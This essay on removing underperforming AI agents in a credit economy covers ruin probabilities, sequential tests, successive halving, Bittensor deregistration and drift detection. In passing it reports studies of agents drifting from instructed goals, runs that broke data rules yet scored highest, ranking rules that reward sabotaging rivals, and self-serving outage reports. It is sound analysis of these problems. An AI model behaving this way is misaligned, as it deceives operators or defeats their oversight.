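In the running example, an agent with 90% accuracy gains 50 credits a round on average, with a standard deviation of 150 (a variance of 22,500). Its reserve is its balance minus the removal threshold, so it starts with a reserve of 1,000. Raising the threshold from zero to 500 has the same effect as halving the endowment. Insurers face a similar problem when they decide how much capital to hold against a run of claims. A smooth approximation is

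chance of ruin ≈ exp(−2 × mean gain × reserve / variance)

For this agent, the exponent is −2 × 50 × 1,000 / 22,500, or about −4.4. That gives a 1.2% chance that the balance will ever fall below zero.

The formula assumes that the balance moves in tiny steps, but this agent loses 400 credits at a time. A calculation that allows for these larger losses uses the number *z* below 1 that solves 0.9*z* + 0.1/*z*⁴ = 1, which is about 0.739. The average value of *z*^(balance/100) stays at its starting value of 0.739¹⁰, or 0.049, from one round to the next. If the agent survives, its balance grows without limit and *z*^(balance/100) shrinks to zero. If the agent is ruined, its last wrong answer leaves a balance between −100 and −400, where *z*^(balance/100) is between 1.35 and 3.35. The chance of ruin must therefore lie between 0.049/3.35 and 0.049/1.35, or about 1.5% and 3.6%. Solving the equations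 for every possible balance gives 2.7%, more than twice the formula's estimate.

The endowment of an agent with 70% accuracy covers about 20 rounds of average losses. The agent lasts 24 rounds on average, because the last fine usually takes its balance well below zero. The table shows what happens when the operator halves or doubles the reserve.

| Reserve | 90% agent ruined, smooth formula | 90% agent ruined, exact | 70% agent, average rounds until removal |
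|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.13% | 44 |

False removals fall exponentially as the reserve grows, while the delay in removing bad agents grows roughly in proportion. Each extra 100 credits of reserve prevents about a quarter of the remaining false removals and gives a bad agent about two more rounds. A good agent faces most of its risk of ruin early. After twenty average rounds, it has 2,000 credits and a 0.13% remaining chance of ruin.

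The right reserve depends on how much a good agent is worth. Suppose agents with 90% and 70% accuracy are equally common among newcomers, and credits measure the value of the work to the operator. Raising the reserve from 1,000 to 1,100 costs about 100 credits for each bad agent and lowers the false removal rate from 2.7% to 2.0%. This is worthwhile only if losing a good agent costs more than about 14,000 credits, or 280 rounds of its profit. Raising the reserve from 500 to 600 is worthwhile if losing a good agent costs more than about 3,200 credits.

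Agents closer to the break-even point are much harder to judge. An agent with 82% accuracy gains an average of 10 credits a round, but with a reserve of 1,000 credits it still has a 54% chance of eventually running out. An agent with exactly 80% accuracy will eventually run out, however large its reserve.

Rent also affects both errors. Raising the rent to 20 credits a round would use up a 70% agent's endowment in about 14 rounds instead of 20, but it would also raise the smooth estimate of a 90% agent's chance of ruin from 1.2% to 6.9%. The rent ablation in *Economy of Minds* gives little guidance on how high to set the rent.

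### The balance as a statistical test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in manufacturing. It decides between two hypotheses while the results are still coming in. Here, the operator would keep a running ratio of how probable an agent's record is at 70% accuracy to how probable it is at 90%. Each wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 3, since 30% is three times 10%, and each right answer multiplies it by 7/9. The operator chooses two error rates, α for removing a good agent and β for clearing a bad one, and these set the thresholds:

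remove the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

clear the agent when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the operator removes an agent if the likelihood ratio reaches 19 and clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Three wrong answers at the start are enough for removal, since they raise the ratio to 27, and twelve right answers at the start are enough to clear the agent, since they lower it to about 1/20. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of 17 questions for an agent that answers 70% correctly and 23 for one that answers 90% correctly. A test with a fixed number of questions would need about 40 for the same error rates.

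The ledger in the running example works like Wald's test. A wrong answer costs four times as much as a right one earns, the same ratio the test would use to compare 90% accuracy with about 66.5%. Changing the payment or the fine therefore changes which accuracies the ledger distinguishes. The balance falls below zero only when the agent's record is at least 28 times as probable at the lower accuracy as at the higher. This limits false removals to 1 in 28, or 3.6%, the upper bound found earlier. The ledger has no threshold for clearing an agent, so a good agent always risks removal, but the risk shrinks as its balance grows.

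*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to agents that may have become worse after an update. It allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few trials to decide. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate takes about 100 trials if the number is fixed in advance. Bhardwaj expects sequential testing to halve that number and reports a 78% reduction in experiments. At $5 to $15 per run, testing an agent on 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, so how much money sequential testing saves depends heavily on the agent.

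The same approach can stop a single run before it finishes. *E-valuator* (2025) builds a sequential test from the scores a verifier gives each of an agent's steps, and sets the test's threshold from an error rate the user chooses. If successful and failed runs produce the same distribution of scores, no threshold can do better than guessing.

These calculations also assume that an agent's answers are independent, but on real software problems, success depends heavily on the problem. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same problem were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The values ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across four combinations of model and agent software. At 0.8, four attempts at one problem provide about as much information about an agent's general accuracy as 1.2 attempts at different problems. An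 agent that receives several hard problems in a row can run out of credits much faster than the ruin formula predicts.

### Comparing an agent with its replacement

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's accuracy doesn't settle whether to remove it. The operator should remove an agent when

value of keeping it < value of a replacement − cost of replacing it

where both values are expected future gains. Past losses don't enter the rule, and the balance matters only as evidence about future results. If the operator can leave the slot empty, that option has a value of zero, so an agent that will keep losing credits should go even if no replacement is available.

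The rule can justify removing a profitable agent. Suppose an agent with 82% accuracy has 200 rounds of work left, which would bring in 2,000 credits. A replacement costs 300 credits to set up and is equally likely to have 90% or 70% accuracy. A good replacement would bring in about 10,000 credits, while a bad one would lose about 1,200 before the ledger removed it. After the setup cost and a small allowance for false removals, a replacement is worth about 4,000 credits on average. That is more than the present agent would bring in, even though the replacement's average accuracy is only 80%, because the operator can stop a bad replacement early. With only five rounds left, even a replacement known to have 90% accuracy would bring in 250 credits, less than its setup cost.

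The operator rarely knows an agent's accuracy and has to estimate it from the agent's past answers. If half of all newcomers have 90% accuracy and half have 70%, an agent that got its first three answers wrong has a 1 in 28 chance of being a 90% agent. An agent that got three of its first fifteen answers wrong has a 43% chance. The second agent still has the 1,000 credits it started with, but its chance has fallen slightly below the initial 50% because a 90% agent would usually have gained credits by then.

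Replacing an agent is a bad choice when the new agent has the same ability and has to start over. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents. They trained several monitors to predict after 20,000 tokens whether an attempt would fail, then replayed the records to see what would have happened if the operator had stopped low-scoring attempts and started new ones. Under a total limit of 75,000 tokens, a new attempt had only 55,000 left. Letting the original attempt continue solved more problems and used fewer tokens on average in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold.

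The monitors mostly detected hard problems and could not predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, they ranked the successful one higher about half the time, which is no better than chance. Restarts guided by a monitor still solved up to 1.98 percentage points more problems than random restarts, but almost all of this gain came from not interrupting attempts at easy problems. The result applies to fresh attempts by the same agent and does not rule out gains from switching to a better agent.

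Replacing an agent wastes less work if the replacement receives what the first agent left unfinished. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system, FailFast–RestartSmart, in which the original agent solved 66.6% of problems. Restarting from scratch gave 66.8%, while restarting with the stopped attempt's code edits gave 71.8%.

### Ranking agents against each other

An operator can also remove whichever agent ranks last, which requires no absolute standard. Ranking adjusts automatically when the work changes. If harder questions reduce every agent's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the zero-balance rule will eventually remove them all, while ranking will remove the same number as before. But ranking removes agents even when all of them are good. Suppose an operator runs ten agents that are each 90% accurate and, every ten rounds, replaces the one that made the most mistakes with another agent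 that is 90% accurate. The operator will make ten false removals in 100 rounds. The zero-balance rule has a 76% chance of never removing any of the original ten.

Removing the lowest-ranked agent can remove the wrong one, even when one agent is worse than the rest. If nine agents have 90% accuracy and one has 70%, and ties are broken at random, the bad agent ranks last after ten questions about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the operator removes a good agent and keeps the bad one. If all ten agents have 70% accuracy, the operator removes only one and keeps nine that lose credits every round.

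A rule that removes the lowest-ranked agent at set intervals fixes the number of removals in advance, however productive the agents are. In the simulated society in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents gather resources and deposit them in shared projects, and every ten turns the software eliminates the agent that has deposited least. Four are gone after 40 turns, so at most two can survive. The rule also gives an agent a reason to sabotage its rivals, since lowering a rival's deposits improves its rank as much as raising its own by the same amount. A fixed threshold creates no such incentive unless the agents compete for the same jobs.

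Under a removal lottery, low-ranked agents are more likely to be removed, but not certain to be. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), an agent's chance of removal is proportional to its rank, with the best agent ranked first. In a population of ten, the worst agent has a 10 in 55 chance of being drawn first, and the best has 1 in 55. The paper shows that such removals raise average performance even when new agents inherit nothing useful from their parents, as long as the ranks reflect real differences in ability. A rising average therefore doesn't prove that copying good agents works. When all the agents are equally able, ranks reflect only luck, and the operator spends resources replacing agents without any expected improvement.

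### Bittensor's two rules

Bittensor, a blockchain network, removes participants by rank. It is divided into subnets, each with its own task, such as answering questions or generating images. Miners do the work, and validators score it. According to Learn Bittensor's *Miner*, a miner's share of newly issued tokens, called emissions, is proportional to its scores. Miners are computers run by people and needn't be language-model agents, but the same removal rule could apply to a population of agents.

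A Bittensor subnet typically has 256 slots, and validators can hold at most 64 of them. Nobody loses a slot while others are free. Once the subnet is full, a newcomer takes the slot of whichever participant has the lowest emissions among those past their grace period. The default grace period (*immunity_period*) is 4,096 blocks, or about 13.7 hours. If two participants are tied, the one that registered earlier loses its slot. The subnet owner's slot is exempt.

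Newcomers pay a registration fee that they can't recover. Bittensor raises the fee after each registration and lowers it over time, so a rush of newcomers makes entry more expensive. The fee discourages people who don't expect to earn it back, and in that respect it works like the replacement cost in the economic rule. But the software never checks whether the newcomer is better than the participant it displaces. The old participant loses its slot before the newcomer has done any work.

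If removing an unprotected participant would leave ten or fewer unprotected participants, the software instead removes the lowest-earning participant still in its grace period. In a full subnet, about 245 registrations within 13.7 hours, or roughly one every three minutes, would be enough to cause this. A longer grace period makes it more likely, because newcomers hold more of the slots at any time.

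Bittensor applies a different rule to whole subnets, of which there can be 128. When a new subnet wants to register and there is no room, the software removes the one whose token has the lowest average price, provided it is past its four-month grace period. Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration* gives the average as

new average = *a* × current price + (1 − *a*) × old average

where *a* is at most about 0.0003, and smaller for young subnets. A brief fall in price therefore barely moves the average, although a subnet that really has declined also keeps its place longer. At most one subnet can leave every two days. At that rate, no more than 60 can enter during a four-month grace period, so at least 68 of the 128 remain open to removal. Holders of the removed subnet's tokens receive a share of its remaining funds.

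Taostats' *Subnet Deregistration Proposal* reports that Bittensor stopped removing subnets in February 2025 and that many of the 128 were inactive by August. Removal resumed that September. This suggests that some removal rule is necessary when slots are scarce, but it does not show that price is the best measure of a subnet's value.

### What a grace period protects

In the running example, a grace period would let a newcomer's balance go below zero without removal. With a starting reserve of 500, ten protected rounds lower a 90% agent's chance of ruin from 12.1% to 7.4%, but they also lengthen a 70% agent's average life from 14 rounds to about 19. Adding 200 credits to the starting reserve instead would do slightly better, because the 90% agent's chance of ruin would fall to 6.7% and the 70% agent would last 18 rounds on average. With a starting reserve of 1,000, ten protected rounds have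 about the same effect as 100 extra credits. If agents have constant quality and get paid immediately, a grace period gives the operator little that a larger starting reserve wouldn't.

Grace periods are more useful when early income understates an agent's ability. A Bittensor miner's emissions start at zero, and validators need time to discover it and send it work. Without protection, a newcomer would have the lowest emissions and lose its slot to the next newcomer. An agent waiting for its first customer to pay has the same problem. In such cases, the grace period should last at least as long as the normal wait for income.

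An operator can also compare agents of the same age. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) describes a rule that keeps a candidate only if its current score ranks in, say, the top half of earlier candidates' scores at the same stage. An operator could similarly compare a newcomer's results on its first ten jobs with every earlier agent's results on theirs. This avoids comparing the newcomer's small balance with the savings of agents that have worked for months, and it works even when agents arrive one at a time.

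### Successive halving

An operator can run a tournament before giving any agent a permanent place, instead of judging agents during their ordinary work as the methods above do. In successive halving, the operator divides the first part of a trial budget equally among the candidates, removes the worse half, and repeats this with the next part until one candidate remains. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied the method to choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a machine-learning model trains.

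Suppose an operator has 16 agents and can run 640 test questions in total. Halving the group until one agent remains takes four rounds, so each round gets 160 questions.

| Round | Agents | New questions per agent | Questions so far per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

An equal division would give every agent 40 questions. Halving gives the two finalists 150 each, so the last comparison is much more reliable. The first cut is less reliable, because each agent has answered only ten questions by then. On ten questions, an agent with 70% accuracy does at least as well as one with 90% accuracy about 19% of the time.

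*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses this method to choose between scaffolds, the programs that run a model as an agent. Its schedule keeps 30 candidates after 30 test items, 15 after 60, 8 after 120 and one after 300. The rounds after the first cut take 3,240 evaluations, compared with 8,100 if all 30 candidates completed the remaining items. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adapts the method to a budget in dollars, since agents differ in what they spend on a task.

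Agents also differ in speed, and ordinary halving makes the fast ones wait for the slowest in each round. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) avoids this with an asynchronous version, ASHA, which promotes a candidate as soon as its results rank high enough among those already in. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that ASHA often does significantly better than the synchronous version. But because early promotions rest on fewer comparisons, ASHA may promote some candidates that would have failed the full comparison.

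### Hyperband and slow starters

Successive halving works badly for candidates that start slowly. An agent that gets 60% of its first ten questions right while it learns the task, then 95% of the rest, would get about 139 out of 150 right, compared with 135 for an agent with a steady 90%. But it would have only about six right answers at the first cut, and would usually be eliminated.

Jamieson and Talwalkar show that if each candidate eventually settles at some level but the operator doesn't know how quickly, no finite trial can prove that a candidate is not the best. Comparing two candidates is safe once each one's current result differs from its final level by less than half the gap between the two final levels. For two agents that will end at 90% and 80%, each result must be less than five percentage points from its final level. Even if an agent performs at its final level of 80% from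 the start, its score on ten questions has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

The operator therefore has to choose between many short trials and a few long ones. Hyperband divides the budget among several versions of successive halving, called brackets, each with a different balance between the number of trials and their length. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a candidate can use up to 81 units of training and each cut keeps about a third of the candidates.

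| Candidates at the start | Units before the first cut | Units used by the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 324 |
| 5 | 81, with no earlier cut | 405 |

The first bracket, for example, runs 81 candidates for 1 unit each, 27 for 3, 9 for 9, 3 for 27 and 1 for 81. Each of these five stages uses 81 units if training restarts from scratch at each stage. Together, the brackets consider 128 candidates and use 1,701 units, whereas running every candidate for the full 81 units would take 10,368.

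In a credit economy, the number of units before the first cut would be a grace period. Hyperband tries five lengths of grace period at once, which only partly protects slow starters. A candidate that looks bad until its twentieth unit and excellent afterwards would fail in the first three brackets. The last two brackets hold only 11 of the 128 candidates, so its chance of getting a long enough grace period is about 9%.

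That loss matters more when slow starters are common. In this example, where Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, the bracket that started with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On two of three harder image tasks, repeating the most aggressive bracket clearly beat all the other methods, including Hyperband, because early results were a good guide. Early results are less reliable when performance curves often cross, because an early leader often falls behind later. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), successive halving chose significantly worse among learning algorithms with such curves than among those whose curves rarely crossed.

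*Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) examines the alternative of ranking candidates by their predicted final performance. The prediction method needs 8 to 64 completed runs to learn what a slow start looks like, and the compute used for those runs reduces any saving. An operator that has used agents for some time may already have records of such runs.

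Removing agents by overall ranking can also discard some that are valuable for one purpose. *Organon* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs evolutionary searches for better programs and can change the rule for which candidates survive. In ten runs, it replaced the rule of keeping only the top scorers. In one of those runs, it noticed that the search had long ago discarded the one candidate with the best result on a particular dataset. The search had used that candidate as a parent only once, but all the leading programs descended from its offspring. The agent then changed the search so that each round also tried to breed from the past candidate that had done best on whichever dataset the current best program handled worst. It could do this only because the search had saved its old candidates. Similarly, an operator that stores the prompts and memories of removed agents can bring one back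 if removing it turns out to have been a mistake.

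## Telling drift from transient failure

The ruin calculation for the running example used a fixed accuracy for every agent. But agents can get worse while they run, so the operator has to decide whether a string of wrong answers shows a lasting change. Drift is a lasting decline in an agent's performance or a lasting departure from its task. A transient failure is a bad result, or a run of them, that doesn't reflect a lasting change in the agent.

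The same losses can also occur if the agent was bad from the start, or if the tasks became harder while the agent stayed the same. The operator can tell these cases apart with three comparisons.

| Cause | Agent's recent results against its earlier ones | Results on a fixed set of old tasks | Other agents on the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient failure | Worse for a while | As before | Unaffected |
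| Drift | Worse, and they stay worse | Worse | Unaffected |
| Never good | No change | Low from the start | Better from the start |
| Harder tasks | Worse, and they stay worse | As before | Worse too |

If all the agents run on the same model, they may drift together, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Rerunning old tasks will still reveal the drift, but it uses compute.

### How much identical runs differ

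Each comparison needs many results, because an unchanged agent can fail a task it solved an hour earlier. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small early differences led to different solutions.

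Results on single tasks varied far more than the averages. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5% every time and 52.9% at least once. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% every time and 88% at least once. So some of its failures were due to chance, and others were on problems it could hardly ever solve.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one mid-range model that ran five times. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), two models' overall success rates varied by about one point between complete runs. An operator can therefore get a fairly stable score by testing an agent on a whole benchmark, but in a credit economy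 the agent earns credits and is fined one task at a time.

A small decline is also harder to detect than a large one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per combination gave the wrong winner 28% to 44% of the time, and reliable comparisons would have needed about 39 to 113 runs per combination. A decline of the same size within one agent would be just as hard to detect.

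Repeated runs can also identify an agent that was never good. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. On one of its expense-reimbursement tasks, a model scored 0.10 in all three runs, while other models' scores varied widely. A consistently low score suggests a fixed weakness, although three runs is a small sample.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that even the latest often failed tasks they could solve. Many were also sensitive to rewording, so a customer who starts phrasing requests differently can cause a drop in performance that looks like drift.

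### Simulated drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes three types of drift. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the purpose of its task, as when a financial agent's reports gradually discuss risks less and opportunities more. Coordination drift affects agents that work together, for example when the agent that distributes the work sends too much of it to the same few agents. In behavioural drift, an agent picks up new habits, such as storing interim results in its conversation history instead of the memory tool.

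To detect all three, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index with twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Three measures of the agent's responses carry 30% of the weight. Tool use and coordination carry 25% each, and the remaining 20% covers output length, new kinds of error and human corrections. An agent's first 20 interactions set the baseline. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

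Waiting for three windows is meant to screen out brief dips, but it may not screen out many. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, the three windows share 48 interactions, so one bad patch lowers the index in all three. The index also measures change rather than quality, so an agent that was bad from the start counts as stable, and one that improves can trigger the alarm.

The paper's best-known figure is a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. All the paper's results come from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows and did not measure deployed agents, although the limitations section mentions financial services data and 18-month observation periods. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath classed systems as drifting by an index that counts errors and human corrections. The 42% is a projection of how much drift might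 reduce task success if it resembles the model, and does not indicate how often real agents drift.

### Measured goal drift

Experiments with real models have concentrated on goal drift, in which an agent stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions might tell an agent to maximise profit while it received news stories and emails in favour of cutting emissions. The drift score was 0 if the agent invested as it did without this pressure and 1 if it abandoned its goal entirely. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to ignore emissions reduced drift significantly. With such instructions, the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree.

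*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which stayed on course for all 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations. But when these models continued from a 30-step history in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted, several of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the variations. An operator that replaces a drifting agent but hands its history to the new one may therefore pass on the drift. Changing the instructions partway through a run didn't always help either, as two of the models continued to pursue the old goal.

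An agent's own mistakes can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a table, and inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, because it was long. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the earlier errors. Menon and colleagues also found reasoning models more resistant to inherited drift, though most were not immune.

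Whether drift keeps growing is unclear. In Rath's simulation it accelerates, with the index falling by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after the first 300. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three open models' word choices diverged from those of GPT-4.1 over short conversations. The divergence levelled off, and reminding the models of the goal reduced it. However, the conversations were too short to rule out a later decline, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without failing at its task.

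### Why a balance hides decline

In the running example, an agent that answers 90% of its questions correctly for 100 rounds turns its 1,000 credits into about 6,000. If its accuracy then falls to 70%, it loses an average of 50 credits a round and runs out after about 120 more rounds. A better past record delays insolvency for longer. In this example, the delay is roughly the number of rounds the agent spent doing well, plus 20. A 70%-accurate newcomer therefore runs out of credits much sooner than an established agent whose accuracy has fallen to the same level.

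In Backlund and Petersson's vending simulation, the model o3-mini stopped making sales after 86 days on average, and runs that went wrong rarely recovered. Its final net worth still averaged $907, equal to more than a year of the $2 daily fee.

If a drifting agent remains profitable, its balance may not show the drift at all. An agent whose accuracy falls from 98% to 85%, for example, still gains 25 credits a round. Some departures from the task even pay better than doing it properly. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, including the seven that scored highest, so an operator that paid by score would have rewarded those seven most.

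### Capping the balance

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to cap the balance. With a cap of 1,000 credits, the agent that falls to 70% would use up a full balance in about 20 rounds at a loss of 50 a round. The exact average is 17, because right answers earn nothing while the agent is at the cap. The operator can put credits above the cap in a separate account that pays for computation but doesn't count towards survival.

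This rule is an example of the CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for noticing when an industrial process has changed. The test adds up evidence of a decline but never lets the total fall below zero, so past successes can't offset later failures. Here the total is the agent's shortfall, the number of credits it is below the cap:

after a wrong answer, new shortfall = old shortfall + 400

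after a right answer, new shortfall = max(0, old shortfall − 100)

The operator removes the agent when the shortfall exceeds 1,000.

The drawback of the cap is that every good agent eventually runs out of credits by chance. Three wrong answers in a row are always enough to remove an agent with 90% accuracy, and such a run will eventually happen. Without a cap, only 2.7% of these agents ever run out.

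| Cap | Average rounds until a 90% agent is removed | Average rounds until a 70% agent is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 247 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 5,800 | 36 |

Both columns assume a full starting balance. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly doubles the time it takes to remove the bad agent, but the good agent lasts more than 20 times as long. An operator with ten good agents would lose one about every 25 rounds under the lower cap and about every 580 rounds under the higher cap.

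### Moving windows and decaying credits

An operator can also ignore the balance and look only at recent results. Suppose it checks every 20 rounds whether the agent has lost credits since the last check, which takes five or more wrong answers. An agent that is right 90% of the time fails 4.3% of these checks, so it lasts 463 rounds on average. An agent whose accuracy drops to 70% lasts about 26 more rounds. A cap of 1,200 is slightly better on both counts, with averages of about 500 and 21 rounds. A moving window, which looks at the latest 20 results after every round, catches a decline sooner than separate checks but gives a good agent many more chances to fail. Windows are easy to explain, but they treat five wrong answers in a row the same as five spread over 20 rounds.

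The 2% charge on balances each round, discussed earlier as a remedy for hoarding, gradually reduces the effect of old earnings. Under this charge, a 90% agent's balance averages about 2,500 credits, with a standard deviation of about 750. If the agent falls to 70%, its average balance reaches zero after about 34 rounds, which is similar to the delay under a cap of 2,000. Chance will eventually remove good agents here too, but rarely once they have built up savings. Newcomers are at greater risk because they start with only 1,000 credits.

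### Retrying, restarting and correcting

Retrying takes the fewest resources of any way to tolerate failure. For the agent that solved 34.4% of problems at the first attempt, up to four more attempts would solve about 28% of the problems it failed. It would fail the rest all five times, so repeated failure on one task often reflects the task more than the agent.

But free retries can hide drift. If an agent with 70% accuracy gets a second attempt after every wrong answer, and the attempts are independent, its accuracy rises to 91%. In the ledger, it looks as good as an agent that gets 90% right the first time, although it uses 30% more attempts. An operator that allows retries should record first attempts separately.

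Restarting an agent from a clean state clears its history and restores its original instructions. If results then improve, the old history may have been causing the failures, or a transient failure may have ended on its own. To find out which, the operator can keep the original agent, start a clean copy, and give both the same tasks.

| | Clean copy does well | Clean copy does badly |
|---|---|---|
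| **Original does well again** | Transient failure | The copy lacks something useful from the history |
| **Original still does badly** | Drift caused by the history | Harder tasks, a changed model, an outage, or an agent that was never good |

If both do badly, the fixed set of old tasks can narrow the cause down further. One success proves little in any of these cases. If an agent is equally likely to have 90% or 70% accuracy, one right answer raises the chance that its accuracy is 90% only from 50% to 56%. The test also uses twice as much compute as running one agent, and a clean restart can't repair a fault in the instructions or the model.

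Some agents can be corrected without clearing anything. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervising model that watches an agent's steps and intervenes when it strays, such as when it keeps researching a film after finding the actress it was looking for. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor improved results by 1.84 points and a trained one by 6.66, with about one intervention per task. In a system of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. A good supervisor can thus save an agent that would otherwise be removed because of its ledger balance, but the ledger must also include the supervisor's tokens.

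### Probation and limits on restarts

After a restart, the operator can put the agent on probation with a lower budget. The safest way is to halve the payment and the fine for each answer. An agent with 70% accuracy then loses 25 credits a round instead of 50, and the operator still learns just as much from each answer. The operator must also halve the permitted shortfall, or the agent will last twice as long and lose as much as before. Giving the agent fewer tokens per job is riskier. It may run out of tokens and fail, as Ye and Tan's agents failed when they ran out of time, and the operator could mistake this for continued drift.

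Restarts also need a limit, or an agent that keeps failing will never be removed. One model is Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone exchanges, in which supervisors restart failed processes. If a supervisor exceeds a set number of restarts within a set time, it stops its processes and itself and passes the failure to the supervisor above. The time window matters because three failures in a minute usually point to a persistent fault, while three in a year may be unrelated.

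Suppose an operator caps an agent's balance at 1,000. The operator restarts the agent with a full balance the first two times it runs out, and removes it if it runs out a third time within 100 rounds. By a rough calculation, an agent with 90% accuracy would last about 4,000 rounds and one with 70% accuracy about 50. But if restarting has no effect on accuracy, a cap of 2,000 with no restarts would keep the first agent longer, for about 5,800 rounds, and remove the second sooner, after about 36. Restarts are therefore worthwhile only if they sometimes repair an agent or help the operator find the cause of the failure.

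### When a provider fails for everybody

Erlang's practice of passing repeated failures upward is useful when agents fail because of something they share. Suppose ten agents with 90% accuracy depend on the same model provider, which goes down for three rounds, and the ledger counts every missing answer as wrong. Three wrong answers in a row remove even an agent at the cap of 1,000 credits, so the operator loses all ten, although none of them has changed. Uncapped agents with 6,000 credits could survive 15 such rounds, so the cap catches drift sooner but also makes it easier for an outage to remove working agents.

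Agents often cope with smaller faults. When Rabanser and colleagues introduced errors such as timeouts with a probability of 20%, most models did almost as well as without the errors. But an agent cannot work around a total outage unless it has another provider. If it pays for failed calls, each retry also uses up more of its credits.

The ledger is wrong because it counts ten failures with one cause as evidence against ten separate agents. If the agents failed independently, five or more would fail in the same round only about once in 600 rounds. The operator can therefore suspend fines and removals whenever at least half the agents fail together, then check the provider's error messages. An agent's own report of an outage is weaker evidence than those messages, because the report would cancel the agent's fine.

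The suspension can't be open-ended, because a provider may also change its model in a way that makes every agent permanently worse. The first few rounds after such a change would look much like an outage. Once the service responds again, the operator can rerun the old tasks. If the agents do as well as before, normal charges can resume. If not, the operator needs a different model or new instructions, since replacing the agents with copies on the same model would achieve nothing.

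Who should pay depends on who could have avoided the loss. If the operator chose the provider, the agents could not protect themselves. The operator should cancel their fines, refund failed calls and waive rent for the three rounds, then claim compensation from the provider if the contract allows it. If an agent chose a cheap provider and arranged no backup, it should pay for its failed calls and lose the income from them. Otherwise agents would have no financial reason to choose a more reliable provider. A customer who paid in advance should get a refund in both cases.

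The outage shouldn't count as evidence of drift, even if the agent has to pay for it. The operator can deduct the cost from the account that pays for computation and leave the capped balance alone. It should cancel only the calls the outage affected, not whole rounds, so that an agent that switched to a backup provider and finished its work still gets paid.

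## How agents behave when they must earn to continue

Insolvency removes agents that earn too little to cover their compute, even if none of them knows the rule. An operator can also state the rule in an agent's prompt, hoping that an agent facing removal will check its answers, waste fewer tokens and finish its jobs. The threat can improve work only if the agent knows the rule, acts as if continuing matters, can improve its results through effort, and can stay solvent more easily through honest work than by cheating.

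### Why the threat could work

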